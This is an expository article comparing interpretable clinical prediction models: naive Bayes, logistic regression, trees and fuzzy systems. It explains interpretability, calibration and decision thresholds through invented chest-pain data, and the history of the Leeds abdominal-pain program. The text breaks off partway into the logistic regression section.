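# Interpretable models in clinical decision support: classification trees, logistic regression, naive Bayes and fuzzy systems compared

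## What an interpretable clinical model is and how one is judged

Clinical decision support is software, or a written rule, that gives a clinician information about a particular patient to help with a decision. It may propose a diagnosis, estimate the risk of a complication or recommend a treatment. *A Mathematical Model for Interpretable Clinical Decision Support with Applications in Gynecology* (Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues, 2012) describes the earliest computer systems of this kind as flowcharts that clinicians designed for a single problem and encoded for a machine. Later systems use statistical models, and the more flexible ones have become very hard for a clinician to follow.

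Four families of model have stayed traceable, at least in their smaller forms. All of them use predictors, which are the patient's findings, measurements and characteristics. Naive Bayes calculates how much more common each finding is in patients with the disease than in patients without it, and multiplies these ratios together as if the findings were independent. Logistic regression adds up the weighted predictors and converts the sum into a probability. A classification tree uses a sequence of questions to sort patients into groups with different risks. A fuzzy rule system uses if-then rules about vague categories such as "high fever", to which a patient belongs to a degree between 0 and 1.

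*Interpretability of Clinical Decision Support Systems Based on Artificial Intelligence* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) divides systems into knowledge-based ones, which hold rules that people wrote down or took from guidelines, and data-based ones, which learned from past patients. It lists fuzzy logic as knowledge-based, logistic regression and trees as data-based, and Bayesian methods under both. Knowledge-based systems are relatively easy to read, but somebody has to collect the knowledge and keep it current.

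Models also differ in what they estimate. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now, such as a heart attack in a patient with chest pain. A prognostic model estimates the probability of a later outcome. The *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* (2021) lists death in hospital, complications after an operation and metastases appearing within five years as examples of prognostic outcomes. Prognosis has an extra difficulty because treatment given after the prediction can change the outcome.

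Suppose that 200 patients arrive at an emergency department with chest pain and that 40 of them are having a heart attack. The staff record two predictors for each patient, sweating and a change on the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. These data are invented for illustration.

| Findings | Heart attack | No heart attack | All patients | Share with an attack |
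|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG change and sweating | 18 | 2 | 20 | 90% |
| ECG change only | 10 | 6 | 16 | 62.5% |
| Sweating only | 6 | 24 | 30 | 20% |
| Neither | 6 | 128 | 134 | 4.5% |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20% |

### Three properties behind the word "interpretable"

Machine learning researchers long called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton (2016) criticized this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and separated three properties that the word had been used for. Later surveys have mostly kept this division.

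A model is simulatable if a person can use the patient's data and the model's parameters to work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. The table above easily meets this standard, since a nurse who knows the two findings can read the risk from the matching row.

Decomposability is a weaker requirement, under which each input, parameter and step must have a meaning of its own, even if nobody could hold the whole model in mind. A question in a tree, such as whether diastolic blood pressure exceeds 150, meets this requirement, and so does a regression weight that expresses how strongly a predictor is associated with the outcome. The inputs must also be understandable, which rules out models built on heavily processed variables. Lipton warns about reading weights one by one, because the meaning of each depends on the other predictors in the model. For example, the association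 between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns how a model is trained. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but there is no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, use the term more loosely for the process by which a finished model turns inputs into an output, provided that process can be fully explored by mathematical analysis.

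*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods and assigns each one primary property: simulatability for trees, decomposability for logistic regression and algorithmic transparency for naive Bayes. Naive Bayes earns its label in the looser sense, because its independence assumption and likelihoods are explicit. The comparison leaves out fuzzy systems. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat these as a kind of rule-based model that is easier to understand because it works in words. This in effect credits them with decomposability, because each rule is a sentence that a clinician can accept or dispute.

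These labels are approximate. Naive Bayes decomposes as well as logistic regression does because each finding contributes separately, as Billa and colleagues note in describing the method. A logistic regression with three predictors can be calculated by hand, though not comfortably. Van Belle and colleagues rated the plain form poorly for manual use but rated the same model much higher when it was reduced to a points score.

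A model's size affects its interpretability more than its family does. In Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' scheme, a small tree is simulatable, a larger one is only decomposable, and a very large one with complicated variables is only algorithmically transparent. Regressions also become less transparent as they gain predictors and interactions, as do rule systems when their rules become longer and more numerous. A tree that takes 200 lines to print, with one line for each question or final group, has about 100 final groups. If it is well balanced, any one patient passes through only about seven questions, so a doctor can check a single prediction in a minute without understanding the tree as a whole. Lipton noticed this difference and suggested two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the computation needed for a single prediction.

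In a fuzzy system with 60 rules, a patient with a temperature of 38.4 °C may belong partly to "moderate fever" and partly to "high fever". Several rules then apply at once, each to its own degree, and the system blends their conclusions, so the reader can't follow a single short path as in a tree. A reader may understand every rule and still be unable to work out the result in their head. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a large tree.

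There is no agreed measure of how large a model can be before it stops being interpretable. Billa and colleagues did not try to score interpretability and used stand-ins such as tree depth. They capped their ordinary trees at a depth of six questions, which still allows up to 64 final groups. This kind of cap is a convention, and only experiments with people can show whether readers understand the trees it allows.

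### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

Models outside these families are often opaque because they are too large or complicated for a person to trace. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also counts secret models as black boxes. A company's formula may be simple, but if the company keeps it secret, it is still a black box to the doctor who has to rely on it.

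The usual remedy is a post hoc explanation, produced by a separate method after the opaque model is built. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that are common with clinical data, SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average risk among the predictors. If the average is 10% and the patient's risk is 15%, it might attribute +2 points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medication. LIME fits a small linear model that approximates the opaque one for cases similar to a single patient.

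An explanation of a model that is interpretable by design shows how the model reached its prediction, which SHAP and LIME do not do for an opaque model. In the chest-pain table, the 90% comes from 18 attacks among 20 patients, and that is the whole calculation. The three SHAP amounts add up exactly to the five extra points, but the opaque model never performed that addition, and many different calculations could have led to the same amounts. LIME's substitute model can diverge from the original, and Padmanabhan and colleagues caution that SHAP's attributions can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary. Worse, according to Lipton, a developer who tunes explanations until users like them may unintentionally end up with plausible but misleading ones.

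Post hoc methods have the advantage of leaving the opaque model's predictive performance unchanged. Lipton also remarks that humans are interpretable only in this way, since the process by which a doctor reaches a judgement may differ from how the doctor later explains it. The dispute over whether medicine should nevertheless insist on interpretability by design is about a decade old.

### Ranking patients and getting the risks right

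A model whose reasoning can be traced can still be wrong, so it must be tested for accuracy like any other. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024), a reporting checklist for studies of prediction models, makes no distinction between regression and machine learning on this point. Two qualities matter most, and a model can have one without the other.

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients with the outcome above those without it. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Among all possible pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without, the AUC is the share in which the patient with the outcome has the higher predicted risk, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

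The invented data contain 40 × 160 = 6,400 such pairs. Take the four percentages in the table as the predicted risks:

- The 18 attack patients with both findings rank above 158 of the patients without an attack and tie with 2, which makes 18 × 159 = 2,862 correct pairs.
- The 10 with an ECG change only rank above 152 and tie with 6, which makes 10 × 155 = 1,550.
- The 6 with sweating only rank above 128 and tie with 24, which makes 6 × 140 = 840.
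- The 6 with neither finding rank above nobody and tie with 128, which makes 6 × 64 = 384.

The total is 5,636, and 5,636 / 6,400 gives an AUC of 0.88.

The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a regression model that estimates how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. ADNEX reached an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. If all its risks were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, although every woman would appear to have almost no risk of malignancy. Van Calster and colleagues also deny that there is any AUC above which a model counts as useful.

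A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks agree with what happens, so that about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. Suppose a faulty program divides the four chest-pain risks by ten and displays 9%, 6.25%, 2% and 0.45%. The ranking is unchanged and the AUC is still 0.88, but the division has destroyed the calibration. The displayed risks add up to 4 expected heart attacks among the 200 patients, when 40 occurred.

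Milder errors of this sort occur in practice. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a comparison of two British models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease in 2 million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients marginally better than QRISK2, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. If treatment started at a risk of 20%, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would be treated using QRISK2, and 206 using NICE Framingham.

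Calibration often fails when a model is used in another hospital or a later year, because hospitals differ in how common a disease is and in whom they admit, and both change over time. Overfitting is another cause. A model too complex for its data fits chance patterns in the original sample, and its predicted risks for new patients are then too extreme. A model therefore needs external validation, a test on patients from another place or time. Van Calster and colleagues describe a logistic regression for obstructed coronary arteries, built on 5,677 patients with stable chest pain at 18 centres in Europe and America. Its predicted risks for 4,888 patients in Innsbruck were too high overall and too extreme. Re-estimating the weights on the Innsbruck data improved the calibration. The four percentages in the invented table have not been externally validated. They match the 200 patients perfectly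 because they are the proportions among those patients.

Researchers report discrimination much more often than calibration. The 2026 review *Prognostic models predicting clinical outcomes in patients diagnosed with visceral leishmaniasis* covers models that predict death from this parasitic disease. Researchers reported a measure of discrimination for every model, but they published enough to compare estimated risks with observed risks for only one risk score.

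### From a risk to a decision

To turn a predicted probability into a decision, somebody has to choose the risk above which the clinician acts, for instance by keeping the patient in hospital for blood tests. That choice depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed case.

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed heart attack does 20. If a patient's risk of a heart attack is *p*, the expected harm of sending the patient home is 20*p*. The expected harm of acting is 1 − *p*, because acting is needless only if there is no attack. The two are equal when 20*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/21, or 4.8%. Above that risk it is better to act, which means the clinician accepts up to 20 false alarms for each attack caught.

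Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) give the general formula in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. With C for the cost of a false positive (FP), false negative (FN), true positive (TP) or true negative (TN), the threshold is

*t* = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP − C_TN).

Correct decisions appear in it because they can lead to harm too. For ovarian cancer, Wynants and colleagues measure harm as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer treated surgically in time, 5 for needless surgery and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. The extra harm of missing a cancer is 95 − 15 = 80, sixteen times the extra harm of a false alarm (5 − 0 = 5), so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. The 20 units in the chest-pain example are likewise the extra harm of missing a heart attack compared with treating it.

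At the 4.8% threshold, patients in the top three rows of the table stay and patients with neither finding go home. This produces 6 missed attacks and 32 false alarms. Counting each missed attack as 20 false alarms gives a weighted total of 6 × 20 + 32 = 152. A 50% threshold would classify more patients correctly, with 12 missed attacks and 8 false alarms, but its weighted total would be 12 × 20 + 8 = 248. The percentage of correct classifications treats both errors as equally serious, which they seldom are in medicine.

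The risk in the bottom row is 4.5%, just under the threshold, and one more attack among those 134 patients would have raised it to 5.2% and reversed the decision. Keeping all 200 patients in hospital would cost 160, so at this threshold the two findings reduce the cost very little compared with using no model, despite an AUC of 0.88. Decision curve analysis makes this comparison over a range of thresholds by plotting a model's net benefit, which is the true positives minus a weighted number of false positives. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues count a measure of this kind as essential, along with the AUC and a calibration plot.

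The derivation assumes that the risks are correct. The faulty program in the earlier example would assign a risk of 2% to the 30 patients who are sweating but have a normal ECG. This is below the 4.8% threshold, so all 30 would go home, including 6 with a heart attack. The cost would rise from 152 to 248, even though the ranking is as good as before.

The threshold is therefore separate from the model. When researchers asked clinicians from different countries at what risk of malignancy ADNEX should lead to more extensive surgery, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. According to Wynants and colleagues, at a threshold of 6% the model detects 98% of cancers and correctly identifies 61% of benign tumours. At 31%, the threshold with the fewest errors in their data, the figures are 88% and 85%. Where there is time to talk, Wynants and colleagues prefer to tell the patient the risk, so that the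 patient can weigh the possible errors. In emergency medicine there is little time for this, and a fixed threshold with a recommended action is more practical.

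## Naive Bayes and the diagnosis of abdominal pain, from 1959

In 1959 Robert Ledley, a dentist and physicist who had moved into medical computing, and Lee Lusted, a radiologist, published "Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis" in the journal *Science*. They proposed using logic to exclude the diseases that do not fit a patient's findings, probability to weigh those that remain, and value theory to choose a treatment. For the probabilities they used Bayes' theorem, which converts the frequency of a finding among patients with a disease into the probability that a patient with the finding has the disease. Doctors need that probability to make a diagnosis, but textbooks mostly give the frequency.

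The calculation combines how common a disease is with how often it produces a given finding. Ledley and Lusted expected the first to vary with place and season, but the second to depend mainly on the disease's biology, so that figures from one hospital could be used in another. Later experience with abdominal pain went against this expectation.

Homer Warner and colleagues in Salt Lake City put the proposal into practice in 1961 with a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. It covered some thirty heart defects and about fifty findings, and it was roughly as accurate as experienced cardiologists. Warner's team multiplied the frequencies of the findings, which is correct only if the findings are independent within each disease. They treated findings that exclude one another, such as age bands, as one finding with several possible values.

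### From prior odds to a diagnosis

Bayes' theorem is easiest to follow in odds. For a disease D and a set of findings F,

P(D | F) / P(not D | F) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(F | D) / P(F | not D)].

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds before the staff know anything about the patient. In the invented chest-pain data, 40 of 200 patients had a heart attack, so the prior odds are 40/160 = 0.25. The second fraction is the likelihood ratio for the whole set of findings.

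This formula assumes nothing about independence, but it needs a great deal of data. With 36 yes-or-no findings there are about 69 billion possible combinations, and no hospital could count how often each one occurs in each disease. Naive Bayes avoids the problem by assuming that, within each disease group, the findings occur independently. The likelihood ratio of the set is then the product of the ratios of its members:

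posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

The independence assumption applies only within each disease group. Sweating and an ECG change tend to occur together among the 200 patients as a whole, largely because a heart attack causes both, but this does not violate the assumption. It fails only if the two also tend to occur together among patients with a heart attack, or among those without one.

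| Finding | With an attack (40) | Without (160) | Likelihood ratio | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG change | 28 (70%) | 8 (5%) | 14 | +2.64 |
| Normal ECG | 12 (30%) | 152 (95%) | 0.32 | −1.15 |
| Sweating | 24 (60%) | 26 (16.25%) | 3.69 | +1.31 |
| No sweating | 16 (40%) | 134 (83.75%) | 0.48 | −0.74 |

A patient with an ECG change and sweating has odds of 0.25 × 14 × 3.69 = 12.9. This corresponds to a risk of 12.9/13.9, or 93%, against the 90% observed.

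Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives naive Bayes the same additive form as logistic regression. The last column shows the resulting weight of evidence for each finding. An ECG change has about twice the weight of sweating, and a normal ECG is rather weaker evidence against an attack than a changed ECG is for one. The prior odds contribute −1.39. A clinician can add up the weights, see which finding decided the result, and dispute any weight by going back to the counts.

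Missing findings are also easy to handle, because the calculation can leave them out. If the ECG machine is broken, a sweating patient has odds of 0.25 × 3.69 = 0.92 and a risk of 48%, the same as the share of sweating patients who had an attack (24 of 50). This works if the reason a finding is missing has nothing to do with the disease. If a doctor skips the ECG because the patient looks well, the calculation ignores that observation.

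### Counting the same evidence twice

The figure of 93% is slightly too high because the two findings are not quite independent. If they were, 1.3 of the 160 patients without an attack would be expected to have both findings (160 × 0.05 × 0.1625), but 2 did. Among the 40 patients with an attack, the expected number would be 16.8, but 18 had both. The true likelihood ratio of the pair is (18/40) / (2/160) = 36, whereas multiplying the separate ratios gives 51.7.

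Stronger dependence causes much larger errors. Suppose the admission form has two boxes for the ECG, "abnormal tracing" and "signs of poor blood supply to the heart", and the staff always tick both or neither. The second box adds no information, but the program still multiplies the odds by 14 twice. For a patient who is also sweating, the odds become 0.25 × 14 × 14 × 3.69 = 181, which is a risk of 99.5%.

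| Findings | Observed | Naive Bayes | ECG counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG change and sweating | 90% | 93% | 99.5% |
| ECG change only | 62.5% | 62.6% | 95.9% |
| Sweating only | 20% | 22.6% | 8.4% |
| Neither | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.2% |

The model becomes overconfident, overestimating high risks and underestimating low ones. Two common checks would not reveal this, because the AUC is still 0.88 and the predicted risks add up to 39 heart attacks, close to the 40 that occurred. But anyone who acted only at a risk of 10% or more would now send home every sweating patient with a normal ECG, the same mistake that the faulty program caused at the 4.8% threshold.

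Clinical findings often overlap. Tenderness, tensed abdominal muscles and pain when the examiner's hand lifts off can all come from the same irritated abdominal lining, so each partly repeats the others. A program can still rank the right disease first despite this overlap. Most of the trials that follow scored only the top-ranked diagnosis, so they did not test the probability attached to it.

### The Leeds trials

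Acute abdominal pain suits naive Bayes well because a handful of conditions accounts for nearly all cases, the diagnosis rests mostly on the patient's account and a physical examination, and an operation often shows whether the diagnosis was right. Deciding when to operate is difficult, since an inflamed appendix may burst if surgeons wait too long, but hurrying leads them to remove healthy ones.

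The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his team in Leeds built a program that chose among seven conditions, including "non-specific abdominal pain", for which doctors find no serious cause. For each condition, it multiplied the prior probability by the frequencies of the patient's findings in that condition, then divided the result by the sum of the seven results. Hasman writes in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, a 1999 commentary, that the team checked how far clinicians agreed on each input item, dropped those they interpreted very differently, and defined the rest precisely.

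The first trial, reported in 1972, covered 304 patients over eleven months at the General Infirmary in Leeds. The team entered the findings that the registrar, a surgeon in training, had recorded on first seeing the patient, and withheld the computer's result from the doctors in charge. The condition to which the program gave the highest probability was correct in 279 cases, or 91.8%. Registrars were right in 77.0% of cases and the most senior clinician to see each patient in 79.6%. The program correctly classified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. It wrongly classified 6 patients with non-specific pain as having appendicitis, compared with 27 for the senior clinicians.

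The comparison put the program at a disadvantage in some respects. Senior clinicians often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The team also counted the program as wrong for eight patients whose disease was not on its list and two whose doctors could not agree on the findings. On the other hand, the clinicians' 27 false alarms may reflect caution rather than bad judgement, because surgeons who fear a burst appendix have a low threshold for operating, while the program always chose the most likely condition. Caution does not explain all the clinicians' errors, though, since the senior clinicians also diagnosed six cases of appendicitis as non-specific pain.

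Counting findings in hundreds of past patients is slow, so some researchers hoped that experts could estimate the frequencies instead. De Dombal's team tried this in 1972 on 472 patients. According to Hasman, the program did significantly worse with clinicians' estimates than with frequencies from real patients, and the team concluded that large surveys were still necessary. Clinicians may be able to understand and question a likelihood ratio even if they cannot estimate one well from memory.

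The doctors in Leeds also improved. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported in 1974 that the share of appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4% during the trial. After the trial closed in August 1972, the figure rose again towards its old level. De Dombal and his colleagues suggested that the doctors had benefited from constant feedback and the discipline of communicating with a computer, as well as from its diagnoses.

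Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, later tested the program in a much larger study, with over 250 doctors in eight British hospitals. They compared 4,075 patients from a baseline period with 12,662 seen after the hospitals introduced it. By then the program ran on small desktop computers and drew on a database of 6,000 patients from 13 countries.

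The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, correctly diagnosed 45.6% of cases at baseline and 65.3% in the test period. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery fell from 313 to 174 a year. The death rate fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

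The program's own accuracy in these hospitals was 68.2%, far below the 91.8% of the first trial. Adams and colleagues thought a weaker result understandable because junior doctors collected the findings, whereas registrars had collected them in the first trial. The 68.2% excludes patients whose diagnosis seemed so obvious that the doctor did not consult the computer. Including them raises the figure to just over 70%.

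Three years later, *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) reported a test on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48 to 59% of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version in 56 to 62%. Clinicians were right in 65% at all three. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula had "no useful role" in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. This conclusion concerns accuracy and does not explain why doctors in the 1986 study improved so much with a program that was barely better than they were.

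### How much came from the computer

The program came with a structured form on which doctors had to record a fixed list of findings. In some hospitals, doctors also received regular feedback on their performance. Either the form or the feedback could have improved diagnosis without the program's calculations.

Adams and colleagues had partly foreseen this. In four of the eight hospitals, they divided 112 doctors into groups with different combinations of the three aids. With forms alone, initial diagnostic accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. With forms and a computer it reached 64.8%, and with feedback added, every hospital averaged at least 68%. On these figures, the forms account for 11 of the 19 percentage points gained by doctors who had both a form and a computer.

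Some of the gain came from doctors leaving fewer diagnoses blank. At baseline, the first doctor had recorded no diagnosis for 14% of patients, and the study counted each blank as an error. In the test period, only 2% were blank. Requiring doctors to write down a diagnosis would have raised the score even if their reasoning had not changed.

Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of the earlier trials, attributed much of the benefit to structured data collection and some to feedback. Sutton also argued that the trials were poorly designed, biased and selectively reported. The 1986 study was poorly suited to separating these causes because it mainly compared one period with an earlier one. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, objected that its hospitals had followed different protocols, so it was in effect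 eight studies reported as one.

Liu and colleagues searched for randomized trials that measured the effect of such tools on patients and found only one, published by Wellwood and colleagues in 1992. Wellwood and colleagues randomly assigned 40 junior doctors to four groups, which saw 5,193 patients in total. In the table, sensitivity is the share of appendicitis cases that the doctors identified in their initial diagnosis.

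| Aids given to the doctors | Patients | Sensitivity for appendicitis | Admitted to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,610 | 28.4% | 42.8% |
| Form | 1,598 | 42.4% | 38.2% |
| Form and computer | 986 | 47.9% | 38.5% |
| Form, computer and monthly feedback | 999 | 45.6% | 34.2% |

The largest gain in sensitivity came with the form. Adding the computer made no difference to admissions, and its extra five or six points of sensitivity are based on fewer than a hundred cases of appendicitis in each group. Even the gain over unaided doctors is statistically uncertain, since Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.035 that rises to 0.07 after correction for differences between doctors. The evidence for the fall in admissions is stronger (p < 0.001), and feedback seems to have contributed to that fall.

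The trial did not confirm the fall in burst appendices. These made up 1.3% of all patients in the unaided group and 0.6 to 0.8% in the other three. The difference is roughly the halving reported in 1986, but with only 46 cases in the whole trial it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). The group that used a form but no computer also had a rate not much more than half the unaided group's.

Doctors who had the computer used it in only half of eligible cases, and they had its output before making their diagnosis in just 39%. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering the program to busy junior doctors, which is smaller than the effect of consulting it every time. The effect of offering it is still what matters to a hospital deciding what to buy. Liu and colleagues calculated that, under stated assumptions, a paper checklist was likely to be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than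 the computer.

Low use was a problem elsewhere too. At one hospital in the 1986 study, usage fell from 64% to 10% as interest faded. According to Hasman, the desktop version took a clinician five minutes per patient, far too long for someone seeing 15 to 20 patients a day. Hasman proposed building such programs into the electronic patient record so that nobody has to enter the data twice. The HELP system at Warner's hospital in Salt Lake City already worked this way.

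### Why the database did not travel

The drop from 91.8% in Leeds to between 48 and 59% in Scotland is too large to attribute to the independence assumption, which was the same in both places. Hasman points to two differences between hospitals, each affecting a different part of the formula.

Referral habits change the prior odds. If family doctors near one hospital send in everyone with chest pain, and those near another send only the worrying cases, heart attacks will be rarer among the first hospital's patients. Suppose 5% of them have an attack, compared with 20% in the invented data. The prior odds are then 0.053, and a patient with an ECG change and sweating has a risk of 73%. A program that still used the old prior would give 93%. A hospital can easily correct this error by counting its own diagnoses for a year and replacing the old prior.

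Clinicians also understand the same words differently, and this changes the likelihood ratios. If the nurses at one hospital tick "sweating" for anyone with damp palms, they might tick it for 80% of patients with an attack and 50% of those without. The ratio there would be 1.6, but the program would still multiply by 3.69. When Ledley and Lusted argued that biology fixes these frequencies, they overlooked the effect of the person who records the finding. To correct the error, a hospital must either train its staff in the original definitions or collect a new database. Hasman warns that using the program without such work could be dangerous.

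Another problem was that the program considered only seven conditions. It scaled their probabilities to add up to 100%, even for a patient with a condition not on the list, such as a torn spleen. A clinician therefore had to recognize such patients beforehand and exclude them. When developers extended the program to gynaecological disorders and indigestion, the results were disappointing.

A statistical comparison by Liu and colleagues suggests that the difficulty was general. They pooled 30 studies of decision tools for abdominal pain, including scores, Bayesian programs and other methods. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in patients with appendicitis divided by the odds in patients without it. The ratio was about eight times as high when researchers tested a tool in the hospital that had developed it as when they tested it elsewhere.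 For example, a tool that correctly classifies 90% of patients with appendicitis and 90% of those without has a diagnostic odds ratio of 81. An eighth of that ratio corresponds to about 76% in both groups.

Tools also did about three times better on this measure when their own developers ran the evaluation. The first Leeds trial had both advantages. The studies differed in many other ways, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar patients from that of optimistic testing.

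### Modelling the dependence, or correcting for it

The direct remedy for dependent findings is to count them together. In the chest-pain data, this means using the pair's own ratio of 36 instead of 14 × 3.69, which brings the risk to the observed 90%. This requires more data. The Leeds program used 36 items, which form 630 pairs, and the developers would have to estimate the frequencies for every pair in each disease, including the rare diseases.

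Séroussi (1986), in *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain when Taking into Account Interactions*, modelled interactions between pairs of findings using data from 6,916 patients, keeping 1,000 for testing. The model was significantly better than naive Bayes on the same data, and its results were comparable to those of clinicians.

By contrast, *The Relative Accuracy of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs*, a later comparison on 1,270 cases of abdominal pain of suspected gynaecological origin, reports no significant gain from interactions, whether the researchers estimated them statistically or took them from expert knowledge. Naive Bayes was close to the best achievable. The smaller sample may be part of the reason, since errors in estimating interactions can cancel the accuracy gained by including them. Both studies also judged programs by their diagnoses, so overconfident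 probabilities did not matter as long as the right disease ranked first.

The gynaecological study also raises a doubt about how readable naive Bayes is. The researchers preferred nearest neighbours, which finds the most similar past patients and reports their diagnoses. They considered it at least as accurate as naive Bayes and more accountable. A doctor may well find it easier to question a diagnosis based on a few similar cases than one based on three dozen multiplied ratios.

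The other remedy accepts the independence assumption and corrects the probabilities afterwards. In *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues (2026) applied it to a version of naive Bayes that turns every measurement into a yes-or-no finding. For each measurement, such as blood glucose, their method tries every observed value as a cut-off and keeps the one with the strongest evidence of association with the diagnosis in a chi-square test. In a well-known dataset of 768 women, some with diabetes, the cut-offs were 127 mg/dL for glucose and 29.8 for body mass index.

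Garcia and colleagues calculate the probability of diabetes for one of these women using only a printed table and a calculator. Her glucose was 171, which is above the cut-off. Of the other women, 64.7% of those with diabetes and 21.9% of those without were also above it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.95. Seven more findings bring the combined ratio to about 62. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 267/500, or 0.53, gives odds of 33, or a 97% probability of diabetes.

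That 97% is almost certainly too high. Glucose and insulin levels are related, as are age and the number of pregnancies, and the calculation counts each as separate evidence. To measure the effect, Garcia and colleagues fitted the line

log-odds of the actual outcome = α + β × predicted log-odds

to predictions for patients whom the model had not seen in training. A well-calibrated model has α = 0 and β = 1, and a slope β below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. For the diabetes data α was −0.28 and β was 0.53. Putting the woman's log-odds of 3.5 into this line gives 1.57, which is a probability of about 83%.

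The calibration slope was 0.50 for a dataset on heart disease and only 0.16 for one on breast tumours. The tumour data have thirty predictors, including the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei, which is close to entering one finding three times. The AUC for the tumour data was still 0.984, and the mean predicted risk of 36.8% nearly matched the 37.3% of tumours that were malignant. As with the doubled ECG, the predicted risks were far too extreme even though the ranking was good and the average was correct.

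Garcia and colleagues corrected the probabilities with beta calibration, which uses a slightly more flexible curve than the straight line above. It raised the slopes to between 0.83 and 0.97. Such recalibration keeps the model traceable because it adds only one formula at the end, but it does not identify which findings are redundant. In the chest-pain example, the right correction would halve the weight of each ECG entry and leave the weight of sweating unchanged, whereas a straight-line recalibration shrinks all the weights by the same factor.

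With the cut-offs, a glucose of 128 counts exactly as much as one of 199. The best cut-off for glucose also ranged from 112 to 159 when Garcia and colleagues repeatedly resampled the diabetes data. Leaving out missing measurements worked about as well as filling them in with averages. No clinicians tried the printed table. The researchers fitted and tested each correction within the same benchmark data, so their results cannot show whether a recalibration from one hospital would hold in another, and the Leeds program had difficulty when it moved between hospitals.

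## Logistic regression and bedside risk scores, from the 1960s

Logistic regression accounts for overlapping findings as the model is built, because it estimates all the weights together, whereas recalibration corrects for them only afterward. The method entered medicine through studies of healthy people's later risk of heart disease.

The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. *Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk assessment*, a statement from the American Society for Preventive Cardiology, credits the study's former director William Kannel with coining the term "risk factors" in 1961. Kannel had described how raised cholesterol, raised blood pressure and an enlarged left side of the heart preceded coronary disease. Patients have different combinations of these factors, so a doctor needs a risk estimate for each combination.

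As with abdominal pain, there are too many combinations to count the cases in each one. *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata* (Breslow and Day, 1980) describes the remedy, a formula that uses information from similar combinations to estimate the risk in each one.

The statistician Jerome Cornfield found such a formula in 1962. He assumed that the measurements followed bell-shaped curves in people who later developed heart disease and in those who did not, with the same spread and correlations in each group. Under that assumption, Bayes' theorem gives the log-odds of disease as a weighted sum of the measurements. In 1967 Jeanne Truett, Cornfield and Kannel applied the method to seven Framingham predictors, including age, cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking.

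The assumption was plainly false for some predictors, since an ECG recorded as normal or abnormal cannot follow a bell-shaped curve. From 1967 statisticians began to estimate the weights by maximum likelihood instead, which does not need the assumption but takes much more computation. According to *The origins and development of the logit model* (Cramer, 2003), a commercial statistics package probably first offered maximum likelihood estimation of the model in 1977. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst had named the S-shaped curve used in logistic regression "logistic" in the 1840s, in work on population growth.

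### The formula and how a computer fits it

For a patient with predictors x₁, x₂ and so on, the model is

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

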